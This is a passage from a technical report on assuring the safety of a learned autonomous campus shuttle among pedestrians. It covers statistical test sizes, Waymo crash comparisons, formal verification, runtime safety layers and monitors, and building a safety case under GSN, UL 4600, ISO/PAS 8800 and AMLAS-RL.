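Suppose simulation and track tests have made the developers 90% confident that the shuttle fails in at most one encounter in 100,000. The most cautious assumption about the remaining 10% is that the true rate lies just above the limit of one in 10,000, where it is hardest to detect. After about 8,300 encounters without a failure, the chance that the shuttle's failure rate exceeds the limit would then fall to 5%. That is little more than a quarter of the original 30,000 encounters.

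With only 50% prior confidence, the same calculation requires about 32,700 encounters, more than the rule of three requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly finds that large reductions in testing depend on a design that justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. The 90% is hard to justify because being confident of one failure in 100,000 is a stronger claim than the one the road test is supposed to establish, and simulators are not yet accurate enough to support it alone.

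Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so a comparison of injuries needs far less driving than a comparison of deaths. But an automated vehicle's ratio of minor to severe crashes may differ from human drivers'. For example, a planner could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still occasionally drive into someone at full speed.

A recent dispute in New York shows how hard this is to settle. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans found that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's ride-hail drivers, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Changing Lanes replies that a single incident accounts for a third of the evidence for that higher rate, which implies only about three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so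 the finding doesn't show whether Waymo's rate of severe crashes is higher or lower than that of ride-hail drivers.

**Using near misses.** Near misses are more common still. In extreme value analysis, engineers record the smallest gap in each encounter, fit a curve to the smallest of these gaps, and extend the curve to a gap of zero, which means a collision. Betschinske and colleagues rate the validity of this approach from poor to good, depending on how it is done.

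For a learned planner, the main objection is that a collision may not be a more extreme version of a near miss. If the shuttle stops two metres from every standing pedestrian but does not respond at all to someone lying in the road, the recorded gaps will not predict that collision. Near misses are useful for finding faults, and a rise in their number is a good reason to stop a trial, but a low number is much weaker evidence of safety.

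### Robotaxi crashes with pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest published record. On its safety page, Waymo compares the number of crashes they had up to June 2026 with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which someone was injured, whoever was at fault.

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range, treating the benchmark as exact |
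|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo's results have been fairly stable as its mileage has grown. In a peer-reviewed comparison after 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer cyclist crashes, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At 96 million miles, the reductions were 92% and 78%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the results are not independent.

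Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash reports and estimates of total traffic in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

That last adjustment is uncertain because the share of unreported crashes may vary by city and by kind of crash. Without it, the benchmarks would fall to about 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes, and the reductions would be 89% and 80%. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the adjustment. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

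IIHS independently compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

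Streetsblog USA argues that average human driving is too low a standard. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone, because nobody keeps separate figures for them. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), partly address this criticism. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. Drivers of the newest cars may still be distracted, but outdated vehicles explain little of the difference.

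The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and expects it to take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. He also sees a tension in that robotaxis may be safer overall yet still do particular dangerous things, such as putting schoolchildren at risk. Engineers should fix a repeated fault if they can, even when the average crash rate is low. Still, chance or underreporting is unlikely to explain reductions as large as those for pedestrians and cyclists, and IIHS reached a broadly similar result for injury crashes with its own method.

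### Why Waymo's record does not apply to the shuttle

Waymo's results show that an automated vehicle can drive among pedestrians and cyclists with few injuries, but not that the shuttle can. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined. The shuttle has different sensors, policy and training data, and it drives on a campus instead of city streets. Waymo also has remote staff who advise its cars in unusual situations, so its results depend on the whole operation, not only the planner.

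Most other robotaxis have no comparable figure. IIHS says US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the US operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but cannot show how often any of them crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is still no common measure for operators' safety claims.

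A record may not apply even to the same vehicle in new conditions. Waymo's figures cover only surface streets, and in November 2026 California ordered the company off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, as reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The figures also combine many software versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release. If the university bought a planner from a company with an excellent record, it would still need to know which version and roads the record covers, and how many of the encounters were like those on its own campus.

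## Formal verification and safety layers that act while driving

Road tests only sample a planner's behaviour, so even 30,000 encounters without a failure cannot rule out a failure in the next one. In formal verification, engineers instead prove mathematically that a system stays safe in every situation within a stated range. They have done this for small neural networks in surroundings where nothing else moves. For larger planners, developers more often add a safety layer, a separate component that checks the planner's output while the vehicle is driving and overrides any output that breaks a safety rule.

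### Proving that no reachable state is unsafe

In reachability analysis, engineers start from a set of states and calculate every state the vehicle could reach from them. Suppose the shuttle is 10 to 11 m from a wall and moving at 5.0 to 5.2 m/s. For each tenth of a second, the engineers' software does the following:

1. It finds the range of outputs that the network could give for any state in the set. Suppose the network always brakes at between 2 and 3 m/s².
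2. It applies those outputs to a model of the vehicle. After a tenth of a second, the speed is between 4.7 and 5.0 m/s and the distance to the wall is between about 9.5 and 10.5 m.
3. It checks whether the new set contains an unsafe state, such as a distance of zero.
4. It repeats the process from the new set.

If the model is right and no set contains an unsafe state, the shuttle cannot hit the wall from any of those starting points. The computed ranges are wider than the true ranges because they pair the shortest distance with the highest speed and the weakest braking, even if the network never produces that combination. The excess can grow with every step, so a failed proof does not mean the shuttle would crash.

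Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, applied this method to a one-tenth-scale racing car driving at up to 2.4 m/s along a hallway with right-angle turns and no obstacles. A small network steered the car using lidar distances. The researchers set out to prove that, starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway, the car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to turn the first corner.

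A full lidar scan had 1,081 rays, but the verification software could handle only about 40. With 41 rays, the researchers had to divide the strip into 100 slices. Each slice took 3.3 hours on average, and two had not finished after 24 hours. The network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went to the models of the car and its lidar, because a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls and the software had to follow both possibilities.

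The team then tested 12 controllers, each using 21 rays, in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The software had completed the proof for seven of them.

| Controllers | Crashes with most reflective surfaces covered | Crashes in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a completed proof | 6 of 70 runs (9%) | 23 of 70 runs (33%) |
| Five without one | 5 of 50 runs (10%) | 21 of 50 runs (42%) |

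Lidar faults caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor registers open space in that direction, and the model used in the proof did not include reflections. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults. In the unmodified hallway, two controllers with completed proofs had only two safe runs out of a combined 20.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is closely correlated with safe driving when the real hallway resembles the model. Their results only weakly support this, because verified controllers crashed about as often as unverified ones in the covered hallway.

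### What an obstacle adds to the proof

The racing car's model has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. A single pedestrian adds at least four more, two for position and two for velocity.

The engineers also have to assume a range of behaviour for the pedestrian. If a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, then after three seconds they could be anywhere within 6 m, which is enough to cross most campus roads, so it is hard to prove that any vehicle moving nearby is safe. A narrower assumption, such as no sudden turns, makes a proof easier but does not cover a student who turns back for a dropped phone.

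An obstacle also changes the sensor readings. Each lidar ray may hit a pedestrian or the wall behind, so ten such rays allow up to 1,024 combinations, although geometry excludes most of them. To verify a planner that uses a camera, engineers would need a model of how people look in every kind of clothing and light.

Later work has mostly addressed the sensor problem. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the real hallway scans to predict which rays would fail. They then proved that the racing car was safe under such faults, with a second network correcting the readings before they reached the controller. They kept the surroundings static and left other road users to future work.

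In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) replaced the sensor model with a statistical limit on perception error. In the simplest version, engineers run the vehicle 99 times, record the largest error in each run, and use the 95th smallest as the limit. Another run under the same conditions will stay within that limit with at least 95% probability. Because the error depends on where the car is, Geng and colleagues set separate limits for different regions of the state space and used them in a reachability analysis.

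The method took between 96 and 283 hours to verify 90 time steps of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must gather speed to climb a hill. It was also applied to a racing car with lidar, a learned perception network and a conventional controller. For the shuttle, error limits measured on empty roads would not hold on busy ones, because the conditions differ. A 95% guarantee is also far too weak for a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters. The simplest version would need at least 9,999 recorded encounters to give a limit at that level.

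*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to a taxiing aircraft and a rover steered by a neural network. Perception error is the only outside influence in its model, so the proof does not have to account for other agents' decisions.

These networks are also tiny. The largest one that Ivanov and colleagues completed a proof for had about 19,000 weights, while Alpamayo-1.5 has about ten billion parameters. A proof covering the shuttle's whole policy among pedestrians is therefore unrealistic for now, but the developers may be able to prove something about a much simpler component.

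### Proving a small checker instead

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) divides decision-making between two controllers. A nominal controller, which could be a learned policy, requests an acceleration. A safety controller passes the request on if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe acceleration. The vehicle must never exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. For a stopped car ahead, the critical speed is zero at the car's position.

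Selvaraj and colleagues' proof allows the nominal controller to request any value within fixed limits, so it holds for any policy that respects those limits, including a retrained one. This is a major advantage for the shuttle, whose road tests have to start again after each retraining. The proof also covers ranges of speeds, braking limits and reaction times. When they compared several designs, they found that small changes in the decision logic could create dangerous edge cases.

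The proof assumes that another component supplies the correct critical position. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the safety controller has no position to stop at, and the shuttle can hit the pedestrian without contradicting the proof.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for such a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car hemmed in by traffic cannot escape a driver who swerves into it, so the rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

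RSS sets a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives in this form:

d = v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r is the rear vehicle's speed and v_f is the front vehicle's speed. The rear vehicle may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front vehicle may brake at a rate of up to b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

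Suppose the shuttle is following a car and both are travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s). The shuttle takes 0.5 s to respond, might accelerate at 1 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 4.17 + 0.13 + 9.75 − 4.34 = 9.7 m.

| Vehicle ahead | Minimum gap for the shuttle at 30 km/h |
|---|---|
| Moving at 30 km/h | 9.7 m |
| Moving at 15 km/h | 13.0 m |
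| Stationary | 14.0 m |

The minimum gap to a stationary vehicle is about 1.2 m more than the shuttle's ordinary stopping distance, because the formula allows for acceleration before the brakes act. If the actual gap falls below this minimum, the shuttle has to brake until it is safe again.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, also covers two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both are responsible for stopping. If the shuttle pulls out round a parked van and meets an oncoming car, with both travelling at 30 km/h, they need about 28 m between them to stop without colliding, assuming the car brakes as the shuttle does.

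The guarantee depends on the values chosen for response times and braking limits. Corso and colleagues note that these must be known to calculate the gap, and that RSS prevents all collisions only if everyone follows it. If the developers assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls to 8.3 m. If the car actually brakes at 8 m/s², the shuttle could hit it at about 12 km/h. It is safer to assume stronger braking, but other drivers are more likely to cut into the longer gap, which breaks the rule again.

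### Control barrier functions

A minimum gap on its own can cause abrupt braking when the vehicle crosses the limit. Control barrier functions allow the layer to correct the policy gradually. The engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a stationary object at distance d, they can use the distance left over after full braking at rate b:

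h = d − v²/(2b)

The layer then requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. For this h, the requirement becomes a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

If the shuttle is 15 m from a stopped car at 30 km/h, with b = 4 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the layer works as follows:

1. It calculates the margin, which is 15 − 8.68 = 6.32 m.
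2. It calculates the limit, 4 × (6.32/8.33 − 1) = −0.97 m/s², so the shuttle must brake at 0.97 m/s² or harder.
3. If the policy wants to keep its speed, the layer brakes at 0.97 m/s², the smallest sufficient correction. If the policy is already braking at 2 m/s², the layer leaves it alone.
4. It repeats the calculation many times a second, and the required braking rises to 4 m/s² if the margin reaches zero.

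With γ = 3, the layer would not yet require braking. A smaller γ makes it act earlier, but may leave no permitted action when several limits apply at once. The shuttle's half-second delay would use up 4.17 m of the margin, so the developers would have to subtract that distance from h.

*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) combines limits of this kind for the vehicles ahead and behind, the lane edges, speed and tyre grip. If no action satisfies them all, the safety layer first relaxes the limit for the vehicle behind, from keeping a full safe distance to avoiding contact. It then allows the car several time steps to return to safety instead of one.

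A policy trained by reinforcement learning without the safety layer collided in 3.07% of test scenes from recordings of German motorways. A policy that trained and drove with the layer had no collisions and reached its goal more often (93% against 83%). But when Wang switched the layer off, that policy collided in 29.27% of scenes, because the layer had always intervened during training and given it little reason to avoid danger. Penalizing each correction during training reduced the collision rate with the layer off to 4.33%. Kuutti and colleagues' policies did not show this dependence, but their car-following task was simpler.

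The experiment included no pedestrians, and the layer assumed an instant reaction. In a second test, where simulated traffic reacted to the car, the policy with the layer again had no collisions but reached its goal in 69% of cases, compared with 88% without the layer.

### Rule-based fallback planners

Instead of adjusting one command, a fallback planner can replace the whole planned path. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, built one for a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving. It works in these steps:

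1. The learned planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The layer checks that the vehicle can physically follow it, that it obeys signals and right of way and stays on the road, and that it keeps clear of the predicted positions of other road users.
3. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle follows it.
4. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives along the lane, which keep a steady speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop.
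5. The layer runs the same checks on these and chooses the passing one closest to the original.

The team tested it in simulations of recorded driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, where other road users could adjust their speed but not their path.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
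| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving far more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer cut collisions by 95%, but the remaining rate is still high, equivalent to about 29 collisions in 10,000 km. The simulation took its road users from recorded perception output, so it could not include collisions with pedestrians the perception system had missed. In one remaining failure, the planner drove close to the centre line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer did not limit how close the car could come to the line.

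Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the time. About 150 miles is far too short a distance to measure a collision rate, and planners have improved a great deal since 2021.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer safety layer on three end-to-end planners over 240 CARLA routes. Argus predicts how the vehicle and the road users around it will move over the next three seconds. It enlarges each predicted outline to allow for error, by half for pedestrians. It takes over only when several recent checks have found a hazard, so that one faulty prediction does not trigger it. A rule-based planner then steers round stationary obstacles and sets a safe speed, and the learned planner regains control after a run of clear checks.

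Argus reduced violations by 64.38%, the average of six reductions covering collisions, missed stop signals and stalling on two benchmarks. Collisions fell by 51% on Bench2Drive and 66% on a set of longer routes. The researchers also gave Argus the exact positions of everything around it to find out how much its perception errors mattered.

| Planner | Collisions per km on Bench2Drive | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions |
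|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

These rates are high because Bench2Drive puts a hazard in every short route. Perfect perception would have prevented only a few more of the collisions. The paper includes a formal guarantee that Argus keeps the vehicle safe if perception and the model of movement are accurate. About four collisions per kilometre remained even with exact positions, so some of the guarantee's other assumptions evidently failed. One candidate is the prediction that pedestrians keep walking in a straight line at constant speed.

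Argus would also need changes to suit the shuttle. Its speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², five times the shuttle's and more than any ordinary road car can achieve. Each hazard check took about 365 ms, and the chosen settings require at least four warnings before a takeover. If the shuttle ran those checks one after another at 30 km/h, it would travel about 12 m before Argus took over.

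### Monitors and the stop that follows

A runtime monitor checks whether the system is still operating in conditions covered by its safety evidence. Some monitors check for unfamiliar inputs, for example by comparing the model's internal features for a camera image with those from the training data and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues consider it often impractical to run these monitors, or those that use the model's confidence, on a vehicle's limited computer.

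False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose the monitor checks ten images a second and stops the shuttle at each alarm. Driving 500 km at 30 km/h takes nearly 17 hours, or 600,000 checks. To limit unnecessary hard stops to one per 500 km, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in 600,000 images. Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping would reduce unnecessary stops but slow the response.

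Other monitors directly measure the conditions that limit the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose one for their valet-parking system that measures conditions such as rain, fog and light. A probabilistic network combines these measurements with evidence about the object detector's training and testing to estimate how far the detector can be trusted at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is. The shuttle could use a similar estimate to slow down at dusk. But the estimate covers only detection, so it would stay high even if the policy drove towards a pedestrian the detector had found.

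When a monitor finds that the shuttle is leaving its ODD, the shuttle needs a safe way to stop. If the limit is 20 pedestrians within 30 m, it could slow to walking pace at 15 and stop at 20. It should brake gently, because the cause is rarely an emergency and passengers may be standing. It should also avoid stopping in a junction or across an ambulance entrance, so the developers have to mark suitable stopping places along the route. Someone also has to decide when the shuttle may restart. Otherwise, it may creep forward and stop again every time the count crosses 20.

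### Where a safety layer fails

A safety layer cannot respond to an obstacle it does not detect, and if it shares sensors with the planner, both are more likely to miss the same obstacle. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 in 10,000 encounters, which is the university's limit. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as low sun in the only camera, both miss the same pedestrian in at least 1 in 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore recommend at least two independent sensing systems for every object. On the shuttle, the layer could use lidar or radar while the planner uses cameras, although heavy rain may still affect them all.

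The safety layer may also brake unnecessarily. About 36% of Argus's takeovers were unnecessary by the researchers' measure (precision 0.639), and it missed about 6% of violations. In Cercola and colleagues' guidance experiment, the corrected vehicle typically stopped with an 18 m margin. A shuttle that did this at every parked car could not finish its route. Lowering the layer's sensitivity reduces unnecessary stops but increases missed violations.

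Sometimes no safe action remains, as when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of the shuttle at 30 km/h. The layer therefore has to act earlier, by enforcing the lower speed limit wherever a parked vehicle could hide someone. This rule needs only the parked vehicle's position and, unlike the learned policy, does not depend on having enough training examples.

### Whether a checker can carry the safety argument

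Some engineers want the safety argument to depend mainly on a checker, because it is small enough to inspect and prove correct. Selvaraj and colleagues' proof supports this approach, and Vitelli and colleagues suggest that a fallback layer makes it safe to deploy even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. A checker is also well suited to the most common fault in the planners tested so far, which often hit obstacles they had detected.

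A good safety layer could also shorten road tests. If it prevents 95% of the policy's collisions, the policy alone can fail in one encounter in 500 and the whole system will still meet the limit of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the policy meets its limit would take about 1,500 encounters without a failure, compared with 30,000 for testing the whole system. If the layer prevents only 51% of collisions, as Argus did on Bench2Drive, the policy can fail in no more than about one encounter in 4,900, and showing this would take about 14,700 encounters without a failure.

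The 95% figure is the weak point because it has to hold for the failures of the shuttle's own policy. The layer may fail in the same encounters as the policy, such as when a child in dark clothing changes direction at dusk. The developers would need to test the layer separately on realistic policy failures. Catching all of sixty such failures would support the 95% figure, but only if they were a fair sample of the failures in service.

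The opposing view is that the planner must be safe by itself. A checker that only brakes cannot decide whether to pass a cyclist or wait, and once the vehicle has pulled out in front of an oncoming car, braking may not help. Engineers can add rules for these decisions, but with enough rules the checker becomes a second planner, which is harder to prove anything about and has to handle the same rare situations that made hand-written planners hard to complete.

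Relying on a checker makes more sense for the shuttle than for a city taxi, because the shuttle is slow, its route is fixed, and stopping is usually acceptable. The developer could reasonably rely on the checker to make the shuttle brake for anything detected in its path and slow down where people may be hidden. The developer would still need evidence that the policy passes, yields and restarts safely, and that it rarely needs correction.

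To show this, the developers have to measure the policy separately from the layer. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report any safety wrapper along with their results, because small differences between planners are otherwise hard to interpret. The developers should run the simulated and track tests with the layer both on and off, and record every intervention on the road. If the shuttle completes 1,000 encounters without a collision but the layer had to brake in 80 of them, the policy may have failed in up to 8% of encounters and would then need more training.

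## Building the safety case

In the safety case, the developers argue that the shuttle is safe enough to drive among pedestrians. They need to make this argument because test reports, proofs and intervention logs are not a sufficient explanation by themselves.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Developers can write a safety case as ordinary prose, but a long one is hard to follow. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, mentions one for an air traffic control system that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the third version. The main elements are:

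| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The shuttle stops for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims add up to a larger one | Argue separately for adults, children and wheelchair users |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The report on 300 track encounters |
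| Context | Rounded rectangle | The conditions in which the claim applies | The shuttle passes parked vehicles at no more than 24 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the argument takes as true | The road has enough grip for braking at 4 m/s² |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a strategy is reasonable | These groups differ in height and speed |

In a safety case diagram, lines connect each claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and the smallest claims to evidence. A diamond under a claim means its support is incomplete.

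Context and assumptions matter most when the environment changes. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain that a safety claim applies only to a particular system, role and environment. The shuttle's old claim, "acceptably safe on empty campus roads", may still be true, but its context no longer matches the campus. A false assumption is harder to notice. If wet leaves reduce grip, the shuttle is still within the stated context, but the claim that it stops in time may be false. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, write that developers have to revisit a safety case whenever its predictions about the system stop holding.

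A clear GSN diagram can still rest on poor evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that the notation shows the structure of an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built from claims. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard does not dictate a design. Koopman, who helped Underwriters Laboratories develop it, describes it as requirements and lessons from experience that shape what goes into a safety case.

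Many of those lessons are written as prompts, lists of things the developers must consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns in its scope statement that these lists are not exhaustive and that design teams should add items for their own ODD. It also calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient. The shuttle's developers could therefore address every prompt and still overlook something specific to their campus, such as a graduation procession.

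ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. According to *A Scalable Framework*, it requires developers to identify hazards caused by the AI's behaviour, define the AI component's boundaries, check the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitor the component in use. Loba and colleagues write that Clause 8 of the standard guides developers in building a structured argument for the AI throughout the system's life.

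The shuttle needs both kinds of argument. A case that follows UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and its operation, while ISO/PAS 8800 gives more detail on the learned policy. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for highly automated vehicles, whose developers also need a framework for the whole automated driving system. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 are two such frameworks.

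### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers use AMLAS, the York method behind the shuttle's data requirements, to produce a safety case for one learned component while they are building that component. Each of the method's six stages ends with a short argument, and these arguments combine into the component's safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developers return to an earlier stage.

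*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS method to reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions. Whether steering left is safe may depend on what the policy does over the next few seconds, so developers have to judge sequences of actions.

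| Stage | What developers do in AMLAS | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the component, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into targets for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians | Targets apply to behaviour over time, and developers note which ones conflict with reaching the goal |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for training, internal testing and verification | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets |
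| 4. Learning | Train models and choose one using the internal tests | Developers also design and record the reward |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that played no part in training, or analyse it formally | Tests look for unsafe situations and for ways of earning reward through unwanted behaviour |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the whole system and log its errors | The log records sequences of events, because a fault may develop over many steps |

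In AMLAS-RL, a separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they cannot tune the policy to pass. If training uses a simulator, its scenes count as data, so the developers must show that the scenes are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps, in which it has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. All positions are random. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel.

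| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of trials | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of trials | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy met all three targets in the random trials but missed two of them when it started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. The verification team also used 5,000 further trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's movements. Calculations with that model gave results close to those of the random trials, so this more formal method did not reveal the weakness either. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage but do not report a corrected policy.

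The example illustrates the process but is weaker evidence of the vehicle's safety. Reaching the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of 57% to 63%, so even the original pass is uncertain, and the lower result near the obstacle could be due to chance. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the team compared it with an average of 15.5 time steps, and many missions could have exceeded 20. A 10% collision limit is 1,000 times the limit of one in 10,000 encounters that the university might set for the shuttle.

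The printed formulas also need correcting. The reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for colliding, and the formal targets swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results suggest these are only misprints. The same errors in the shuttle's software could produce a dangerous policy or lead to one being approved, so someone other than the author should check every formula in a safety case.

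### The shuttle's argument

The shuttle's case might have the following outline. The numbers are the illustrative limits and test sizes from earlier stages of the work.

- **Top claim:** The shuttle, with its frozen policy and safety layer, is acceptably safe in the new ODD.
    - *Context:* The campus route at up to 30 km/h, with the pedestrians, cyclists, traffic and parked vehicles listed in the ODD. "Acceptably safe" means at most one collision with a person per million kilometres.
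    - *Assumption:* The university's counts of road users remain accurate.
    - *Strategy:* Argue from detecting an obstacle to responding to it, then cover the remaining risk and later changes.
    - **Claim 1, detection:** The shuttle detects every kind of obstacle in the ODD early enough to respond.
        - *Evidence:* Tests with dummies at measured distances in each kind of light and weather, and a count of the obstacles that the planner and safety layer both miss.
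        - *Empty-road record:* Supports only the reliability of the sensors and computers, assuming that the hardware is unchanged.
    - **Claim 2, planner response:** The policy slows down where people may be hidden, starts braking within 0.5 s, and passes, yields and restarts safely.
        - *Evidence:* Closed-loop simulations and track tests with the safety layer off, paired tests, and a repeat of the obstacle-free tests.
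        - *Empty-road record:* Would support lane keeping only if the policy were unchanged, so after retraining it is just a baseline.
    - **Claim 3, safety layer:** The layer prevents at least 95% of the collisions that the policy would cause, and the shuttle makes at most one unnecessary hard stop per 500 km.
        - *Evidence:* A proof of the layer's braking logic, 60 realistic policy failures that the layer catches, and 1,500 km without an unnecessary hard stop.
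        - *Empty-road record:* Supports brake reliability, assuming that brakes which managed gentle stops also pass emergency-stop tests.
    - **Claim 4, residual risk:** When a person steps out from behind a parked vehicle, the shuttle hits them at most once in 10,000 encounters.
        - *Evidence:* About 30,000 such encounters without a failure, or fewer if earlier evidence justifies strong confidence.
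        - *Empty-road record:* No support under any reasonable assumption.
    - **Claim 5, monitoring:** The operator notices when any of these claims stops being true, and halts the service in time.
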